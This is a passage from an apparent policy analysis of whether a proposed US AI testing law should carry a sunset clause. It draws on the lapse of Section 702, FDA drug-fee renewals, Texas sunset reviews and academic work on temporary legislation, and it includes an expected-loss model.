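That argument returned in April 2026. House leaders failed to pass a five-year renewal and then the 18-month renewal that President Trump wanted, so Congress extended the law for ten days (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026). On 29 April the House passed a three-year bill that included criminal penalties for abuse and required the FBI to justify searches in writing (ABC News, *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate*, 2026). The bill also included an unrelated ban on a central bank digital currency. The Senate wasn't ready to accept the bill, and Congress extended the law for another 45 days. The House vote for that extension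 was 261 to 111 (Michigan Public, 2026).

The final obstacle was an appointment that had little to do with the law. The two parties were close to another extension when the president chose Bill Pulte, a housing official with no intelligence background, as acting director of national intelligence. Democratic support then collapsed (Grayer, Kim and DeChalus, 2026, *FISA*). The House rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218, with 19 Republicans voting against it (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Key US surveillance law expires after Congress fails to agree on extension*). This was Section 702's first lapse, as DiMolfetta (2026) had warned it would be in *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*.

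Collection under Section 702 continued after the law lapsed. A federal court approves the programme for a year at a time, and KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) explains that an approval stays valid even if the law expires. The current approvals last until 17 March 2027. Companies that refuse to comply risk a fine of $250,000 a day. In November the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, told Congress that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Clayton still wanted the law renewed quickly, before companies began to resist.

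The continuing approvals protected intelligence work from an accidental lapse in the law, but they also made it easier for Congress to miss the deadline. The effective deadline is now in March, when the new Congress will be in office. Some supporters of the programme want to renew it before then by adding it to the defence bill. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) argues that these supporters are hurrying because the incoming Democratic majority would probably insist on reforms. If they succeed, Congress will renew the law without a separate vote on the warrant requirement.

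### Drug-review fees and the price of reliable renewal

Drug companies have paid part of the cost of reviewing their products since 1992, when the Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) start charging them fees. The fee for an application with clinical data is now more than $4 million. Congress authorises the fees for five years at a time and renewed them in 1997, 2002, 2007, 2012, 2017 and 2022. Only the first renewal came late, by about seven weeks. The current authority runs to 30 September 2027.

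Preparation for each renewal starts about two years ahead. FDA officials and trade groups negotiate how much the industry will pay and what the agency will do in return. They record the agency's commitments in a letter of performance goals, which goes to Congress with the proposed fees. The central goal is to decide 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority ones within six. For most new drugs, these periods start 60 days after the company applies.

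A refusal counts as a decision, so the FDA can meet its review-time goals without approving the drug. If the FDA is late, the drug stays off the market. In this respect the goals are safer than the deadline in the American AI Security Act, which would let a developer release a model once the NSA's deadline had passed.

Each year, the FDA must send Congress one report on how well it met the goals and another on how it spent the fees, so by the final year Congress has four years of comparable figures. The agency must also consult patient groups, publish minutes of its talks with the industry, and deliver the package by 15 January, eight and a half months before the fees expire.

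The GAO reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. It also found that the share of new drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons had risen slightly, from 3.1% to 3.5%.

There is some evidence that the review deadlines distorted decisions. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that approvals bunched up in the weeks before the deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times as likely as others to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, and withdrawals are so rare that any estimate of the difference is imprecise. The bunching is easier to establish than the harm. One would expect bunching when reviewers have a deadline, and AI testers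 with 30 or 60 days would be under the same pressure.

The goals letter sets these review deadlines, but the expiry date gives the industry a regular chance to insist on them. Fees pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs. If Congress failed to renew them, the agency would have to dismiss thousands of staff, so its managers can't easily walk away from the negotiations. For the first ten years, the FDA could not spend the fees on monitoring drugs after approval, which patients needed more than companies did.

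Renewal has sometimes served the public better. In 2007, after the painkiller Vioxx was found to raise the risk of heart attacks, Congress used the bill renewing the FDA's user fees to let the agency order safety studies and label changes for drugs already on sale. In 2022, by contrast, Congress stripped most of the policy changes from the bill and renewed the fees on the last possible day, as part of a stopgap spending law. It passed several of the changes separately that December.

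An AI testing body funded by fees would probably depend more on each company than the FDA does. Hundreds of companies pay for drug reviews, but only a handful train frontier models, so losing one could leave the testing body short of money. Fees set by law, with no industry agreement about how fast to test, would keep the funding reliable without requiring the body to bargain with companies.

### Sunset reviews in Texas and other states

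The states tried expiry dates on a far larger scale. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and by the early 1980s about three dozen states had one. These laws set end dates for lists of agencies and required a review of each agency before its date. About a dozen states later repealed or suspended their laws, often because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few important agencies.

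Texas passed its sunset law in 1977 and still uses it. The law covers about 130 agencies, most of which come up for review every twelve years. An agency due to expire on 1 September 2029 would write a self-evaluation in 2027. The staff of the Sunset Advisory Commission would then spend months examining the agency, publish their findings and hold a public hearing. The commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, would vote on recommendations in time for the legislature to consider a bill in the spring of 2029. If no bill passed, the agency would have up to a year to wind up its affairs.

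By the commission's count, Texas has closed about 40 agencies outright in nearly fifty years, and about 50 more whose work it moved elsewhere. Many were minor boards. The changes to surviving agencies matter more. The legislature adopts about four-fifths of the commission's recommendations, which cover matters such as complaint procedures, overlapping licences and who may sit on a board. It is hard to know how many of these changes would have happened without the deadline, and the commission is not a neutral judge of its own success. Still, no federal expiry date leads to such regular work on the routine parts of an agency's law.

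Texas legislators have also failed to renew agencies they meant to keep. In 2017 a dispute between the two chambers over unrelated bills stopped the legislature from renewing five agencies, including the board that licenses doctors. The governor had to call a special session to save them. Two years later legislators failed to renew the plumbing board because they couldn't agree on whether to move its work to another agency. The governor kept it running with emergency powers left over from Hurricane Harvey. Both failures came at the final vote, after the careful review had taken place.

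### Why some deadlines led to a review

CFATS and the information-sharing law both lapsed even though industry and large majorities in Congress favoured them, so public support does not explain the differences. Drug fees also have broad support, but someone has a legal duty to prepare their renewal months ahead. Texas goes further and gives that job to people who don't work for the agency. With CFATS, the GAO's findings on duplication had been public for two and a half years before the deadline, but nobody was required to respond to them or turn them into a bill. They came up again as an objection when there was one day left to address it.

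The Senate makes this worse by passing many routine renewals by unanimous consent, which lets one member stop them. Leaders can overcome the objection, but that takes days of debate they may prefer to spend on something else. Most small programmes therefore end up attached to a spending or defence bill, where their renewals pass with little scrutiny or fail with the rest of the bill. A guaranteed vote by a set date would deal with this better than another extension. Congress already uses such procedures for some decisions, including military base closures.

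Very short renewals have been the least productive. Legislators can't hold serious hearings in ten or 45 days, yet Congress repeatedly extended both the information-sharing law and Section 702 for such short periods in 2026. Automatic renewal is more likely when a programme pays many salaries, as the drug fees do, or when its supporters can warn that an attack could come the day after it ends. Congress renewed Section 702 without changes at its first deadline in 2012.

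Legislators also need to consider what happens if they miss the date. CFATS stopped overnight, so the public suffered for the Senate's failure to act. Section 702 kept running, and Congress felt able to leave for its recess. The Texas wind-down period is a reasonable compromise because it lets the agency finish its work but not continue indefinitely.

S. 2938's seven-year sunset has almost none of these protections. The bill would not require anyone outside the Energy Department to review the programme, or any committee to vote by a given date. With a few dozen testers and no large group of voters supporting it, the programme would resemble CFATS more than the FDA. Congress should order an independent review in the fifth year if it wants to make a deliberate decision about renewal in the seventh.

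## The arguments for and against an expiry date

Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing. That default matters a great deal because passing any law is hard. When the first US Congress debated import duties, Elbridge Gerry argued for an end date because otherwise the president or a single chamber could block repeal. Critics of a permanent AI testing programme would likewise need both chambers and the president to end it, whereas a temporary programme would end if either chamber refused to renew it.

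### Having to prove itself

The best reason to put an end date on an AI testing programme is that nobody yet knows how to do the testing well. Even the threshold of 10²⁶ operations is only a guess at where serious danger begins. Gersen favours temporary laws for newly recognised risks because legislators have to decide again once they know more. A deadline also makes the decision public. Alexander Hamilton defended the Constitution's two-year limit on army funding by arguing that Congress would have to debate the army regularly and vote in front of its constituents.

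Kysar (2011) replies in *Lasting Legislation* that Congress can amend a permanent law whenever it learns something new. One example is a ban on travel to the United States by HIV-positive foreigners, which Congress wrote into law in 1993 and lifted in 2008, after scientific opinion had changed. But Congress took fifteen years to lift the ban, so the example supports Gersen's argument at least as well.

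A better objection is that legislators may ignore what they have learned. Gersen concedes that Congress extended a tax credit for employers despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. His main case study also gives mixed support for expiry dates. In 2002 Congress agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorism for three years, although the market had already recovered significantly from the attacks of September 2001. The deadline prompted a review and a modest correction, in which Congress raised the level of losses at which the government would step in. Congress also extended the programme to a new end date.

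An expiry date should also help legislators correct a law passed in panic, since they can reconsider it once the fear has passed. But Kysar points out that people also underreact to risks, because they get used to dangers they already live with and give more weight to immediate losses than to future ones. Testing AI delays products now, while much of the harm it is meant to prevent lies in the future. Legislators who feel calmer about AI in seven years may just have got used to its risks.

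A safety programme's value is also hard to prove. Seven years without an AI-assisted biological attack could mean that testing worked or that it was never needed. Legislators would need other evidence, such as the weaknesses testers found and whether developers fixed them, and the programme would have to collect it from the start. Even this evidence could mislead them, because companies behave differently under a law they expect to end. A developer might put little effort into cooperating, and the poor results would then count against renewal.

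### Does an end date help a bill pass?

Supporters of a controversial bill often offer an end date as a compromise. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) cites a study by Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel of 1,025 bills from the Congress of 2007 to 2009. About 13% of the bills with time limits became law, compared with 5% of the permanent ones. The two groups probably differed in other ways, since spending bills usually have time limits and Congress has to pass some of them. Using a statistical model, Fagan and Bilgel estimated that a sunset clause increases a bill's chance of passing by about 60%.

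Underhill and Ayres tested the idea more directly by asking 1,639 American adults to judge proposed laws on drug overdoses or the health of people on Medicaid. They randomly varied each law's political slant and whether it had an end date. End dates didn't raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws, but didn't have the same effect on conservatives judging liberal laws. The respondents were ordinary adults in 2019, not legislators considering AI, so this is weak evidence about Congress. Still, it gives Democrats drafting a testing law next year some reason to doubt that an end date will win over Republicans.

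How legislators present the choice between a temporary and a permanent law may matter more. In *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures* (Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues, 2020), Israelis considered a proposal to let interrogators use physical force on terrorism suspects. The temporary and permanent versions were about equally popular when each person saw only one. When people could choose, 44% chose the temporary version, 17.5% the permanent one and 39% neither.

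The same researchers found that 59% would approve the policy if it was new, but 75% would extend it if it was already in force, even though nobody had told them whether it worked. An end date can therefore help a doubtful measure pass, and people then become reluctant to give it up. Anyone who would accept secret NSA reviews only because they were temporary should worry that they may be extended.

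Actual legislatures are less predictable. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) reports in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist Governance* that most of the temporary laws he studied in the Israeli parliament expired. This doesn't necessarily contradict the survey, because respondents only have to select an answer to extend a policy, while in a parliament someone has to write the bill, find time for it and win the vote. The study also casts doubt on the idea that temporary laws lead to better regulation.

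This may be partly because legislators use end dates for different purposes. *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation* (Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit, 2019) separates the use of end dates as a regulatory tool from their political uses. Sponsors who want to learn from a testing law should also provide for an evaluation and fund it. Without an outside evaluation, the sunset in S. 2938 would be more useful for winning votes than for learning.

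### Capture and overreach

An end date gives the legislature more power over the executive. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes sunset reviews as a bargaining tool that makes a legislature's threat to close an agency credible. If CAISI had needed renewal in 2026, Congress could have demanded that it be free to publish again. A testing agency that collected model weights it didn't need would also have to explain why to legislators who could close the programme.

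However, renewals also give lobbyists regular opportunities to influence the law. Kysar describes how short-lived tax breaks keep lobbyists employed and bring legislators repeated campaign contributions. When asked why Congress didn't make the breaks permanent, one member replied, "I'd lose all my friends!" Frontier developers are few, rich and well organised, and could use each renewal to bargain for weaker tests. They would lobby over a permanent law too, but Congress could more easily ignore them if it didn't have to pass anything. This is a good argument against renewing a testing law every year or two, but a weaker one against a single renewal after seven years.

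### Deadlock and the opponents' veto

The most serious objection to a sunset clause is that a useful programme can end by accident, as the chemical security programme did after one senator objected. Defenders of sunsets can answer with Gerry's argument that a permanent law gives the programme's supporters a similar veto over repeal. This is true, but the two vetoes don't necessarily do equal harm. Blocking a repeal leaves the programme in place for Congress to reconsider the next year, whereas blocking a renewal may break up a team that took years to assemble.

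A programme may also expire for reasons unrelated to how well it works. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends on the permanent policy that would apply without the temporary law, and on whether key legislators find that policy acceptable. If a compulsory testing programme lapsed today, voluntary testing by CAISI and the NSA would remain. The president prefers that arrangement, so he would have little reason to sign a renewal, however good the programme's record was.

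Some evidence from American states is more encouraging. Quandt reports in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* that sunsets work best when the threat of expiry is credible and legislators actively decide whether to renew. Sunset laws that applied to whole agencies were associated with the most consistent gains, although their size varied between states.

But a credible threat of closure also drives staff away. A specialist choosing between a government laboratory and a much better-paid job at a developer would count an approaching end date against the laboratory. Companies also plan around such dates. General Electric warned its investors that a tax provision was due to expire in 2008, although Congress had extended it on all four previous occasions. A developer might hesitate to build a secure facility for government testers if the programme had only a year left.

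Gersen replies that a distant end date has little effect, because people treat a long temporary law as permanent until the date gets close. The damage to a seven-year programme should therefore come mostly in the last year or two, and Congress could limit it by voting early. Ranchordas (2015), in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations*, adds that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary for laws to keep up with society and provide certainty in the long run. This argument seems right for a rule like a compute threshold, which would otherwise become steadily less relevant, but it is less convincing for the jobs of testing staff.

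### Is seven years the right length?

A seven-year law passed in December 2019 would be expiring this month. At the time, OpenAI had just released the full version of GPT-2, a model that could write a few plausible paragraphs. Rules designed around GPT-2 would have been out of date long before now, but a testing body founded that year would have been very useful in 2026 if it had kept its staff. Congress could require a review of the technical rules every year or two while letting the testing body run for longer.

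Choosing the end date is harder than choosing the length of the term. Ideally a law would expire when it begins to do more harm than good, but as Kysar argues, nobody can identify that point in advance. If S. 2938 became law in January 2027, Congress would have to consider renewal in 2033, the first year of a presidential term, when many of the officials responsible for AI would be new. A war or a financial crisis that year could draw Congress's attention away from the renewal. Expiring laws also compete with one another for attention. A 1992 study that both Gersen and Kysar cite found that expiring laws significantly constrained the agendas of 56% of congressional committee chairs.

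### The body, the duties and the ban on state laws

An AI law could set an end date for the testing body, for developers' duties or for a ban on state laws. The politics of renewal differ for each.

Few groups are likely to defend a testing body. It protects the general public, who may not notice if it closes. Developers might miss its free advice but would hardly fight for it. With an expiry date, the body could therefore easily close without anyone deciding that it should. As the date approached, its director might also avoid offending companies with friends in Congress, or exaggerate dangers to make the body seem indispensable.

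*Duties on developers* are different because companies would benefit if the duties lapsed. A company that disliked compulsory testing would need only one chamber to fail to renew it, and could put off expensive compliance work in the final months. But the duties restrict what people may do, so it is more reasonable to ask the government to justify them again. If only the duties lapsed, testing would become voluntary but the testers would keep their jobs. S. 2938 wrongly does the reverse by letting only its programme expire.

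If a ban on state laws had an expiry date, developers would need Congress to renew it. They have the money and contacts to get Congress's attention, and if Congress deadlocked, the states would regain their powers. Developers would therefore have a reason to offer something in return for renewal, such as support for federal testing. The three-year ban in the draft Great American AI Act would have given them that reason. The main risk is that Congress would renew the ban with little debate, as part of a large spending or defence bill.

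An end date is safest on a provision that well-organised people want to keep. Congress could therefore make the ban on state laws expire whenever the federal testing programme does. Developers who wanted to keep the ban would then have to help renew the programme.

### A simple model

The choice depends on how often each kind of mistake happens and how much it costs. The following quantities are enough for a rough comparison:

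- p is the chance that the programme deserves to continue
- q is the chance that Congress renews a deserving programme in time
- r is the chance that Congress repeals a bad programme when there is no sunset
- s is the chance that Congress renews a bad programme anyway
- L is the loss if a deserving programme lapses
- K is the loss if a bad programme continues

With a sunset, Congress can lose a good programme or renew a bad one, so the expected loss is p(1−q)L + (1−p)sK. Without one, the only mistake in the model is failing to repeal a bad programme, which has an expected loss of (1−p)(1−r)K. The sunset is therefore better when

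p(1−q)L < (1−p)(1−r−s)K.

Suppose that p = 0.8, q = 0.85, r = 0.1 and s = 0.4. These numbers are illustrative and not estimates. The left side is 0.12L and the right side is 0.10K, so the sunset is better only if L is below about 0.83K. If K were $100 million, for example, the sunset would be better only if losing a good programme cost less than about $83 million. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

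| Change | The sunset is better if L is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.83K |
| Congress renews good programmes more reliably (q = 0.95) | 2.5K |
| The programme is as likely to be bad as good (p = 0.5) | 3.3K |
| Congress often repeals bad programmes without a sunset (r = 0.5) | 0.17K |
| Congress renews bad programmes as often as good ones (s = 0.85) | 0.08K |

The last row matters most because it shows that a sunset is almost never worth the risk if renewal has nothing to do with merit, as *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* suggests. Reliable renewal of good programmes also matters, since raising q from 0.85 to 0.95 triples the largest loss at which a sunset is still worthwhile.

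L and K vary between parts of an AI law. A small testing body that can't block a release does limited harm if it continues needlessly, so K is low and a sunset is hard to justify. K is higher for a power to hold back models, since a bad decision could keep useful products off the market. K may be higher still for a ban on state laws, which could leave the public with little protection if the federal programme is poor.

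The model leaves out a lot. It treats a programme as either good or bad, but the main benefit of the Texas reviews has been to improve the agencies that survive. It omits the cost of the review and the loss of staff who leave before the expiry date. It also assumes that the sunset doesn't change the programme, though officials facing a deadline might work harder or more timidly. L depends on how long a lapse lasts, and a legislature may not approve a programme without a sunset. Finally, the model covers only one renewal. If a good programme has an 85% chance of being renewed each time, its chance of surviving three renewals is 61%.

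### Alternatives to a plain sunset clause

Legislators can choose from several other arrangements, and can combine some of them.

| Arrangement | If the legislature does nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review clause | The programme continues | Legislators can ignore the review |
| Extension unless a chamber objects | The programme continues for another term | Probably unconstitutional for a US statute |
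| Expiry tied to an event | The event decides | Someone has to judge whether it has happened |
| Guaranteed vote on renewal | The vote takes place anyway, and the programme ends if renewal fails | A chamber can change its own rules |
| Wind-down period | The programme closes gradually | Legislators may take the deadline less seriously |

A review clause is the safest choice for a useful programme, but the review may change nothing if nobody has to respond to it. The clause would work better if the law required a committee to hold a hearing on the findings and publish a response.

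The European Commission's power to amend parts of the AI Act is extended automatically unless a legislative chamber objects. Congress probably couldn't copy this arrangement, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one chamber acting alone can't exercise a legislative veto. Congress could require both chambers to pass a resolution and send it to the president to stop an extension, but that would differ little from an ordinary repeal.

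Tying a law's expiry to an event can work better than setting a date. For example, a ban on state laws could expire if the federal government had not licensed any assessors within a year. De Mooy's proposed trigger for missed reports under Order 14409 also works this way. Underhill and Ayres discuss laws that expire unless an evaluation finds them effective. A good result could either only allow the legislature to renew the law or keep it in force automatically. Automatic continuation would protect a successful testing programme from legislative deadlock, but it would give the evaluator a great deal of power, and both developers and officials would try to influence the result.

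A *guaranteed vote* deals most directly with deadlock. In 1979 Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a schedule for reviewing groups of federal agencies, with recommendations from the president. If the committees didn't act within a year, the proposals would go automatically to the floor of each chamber for a vote. A similar rule for AI testing would prevent one senator or an uninterested chairman from ending the programme by delay. However, Kysar stresses that Congress enforces its own procedural rules and often evades them, and the president could still veto a renewal. But members would at least have to vote openly to close the programme.

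A *wind-down period* limits the damage if the renewal vote fails or comes late. The Bankruptcy Act of 1800 was to last for five years and then until the end of the next session of Congress, but cases already under way could be completed after it expired. A testing law could give the body a year to finish its current tests, with enough money to keep its staff. During that year it would accept no new models, and developers' duties would cover only models already under test. If Congress renewed the law in month eight, the staff would still be in place. If it didn't, the body would delete the model weights it held, pass details of unfixed weaknesses to another agency, and store its test records in a secure archive.

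For a testing body, the best combination is an independent review in the fifth year, a guaranteed vote in the sixth and a year's wind-down after the seventh. The early vote would give staff and developers at least a year's notice and leave time to try again if the first bill failed for an unrelated reason.
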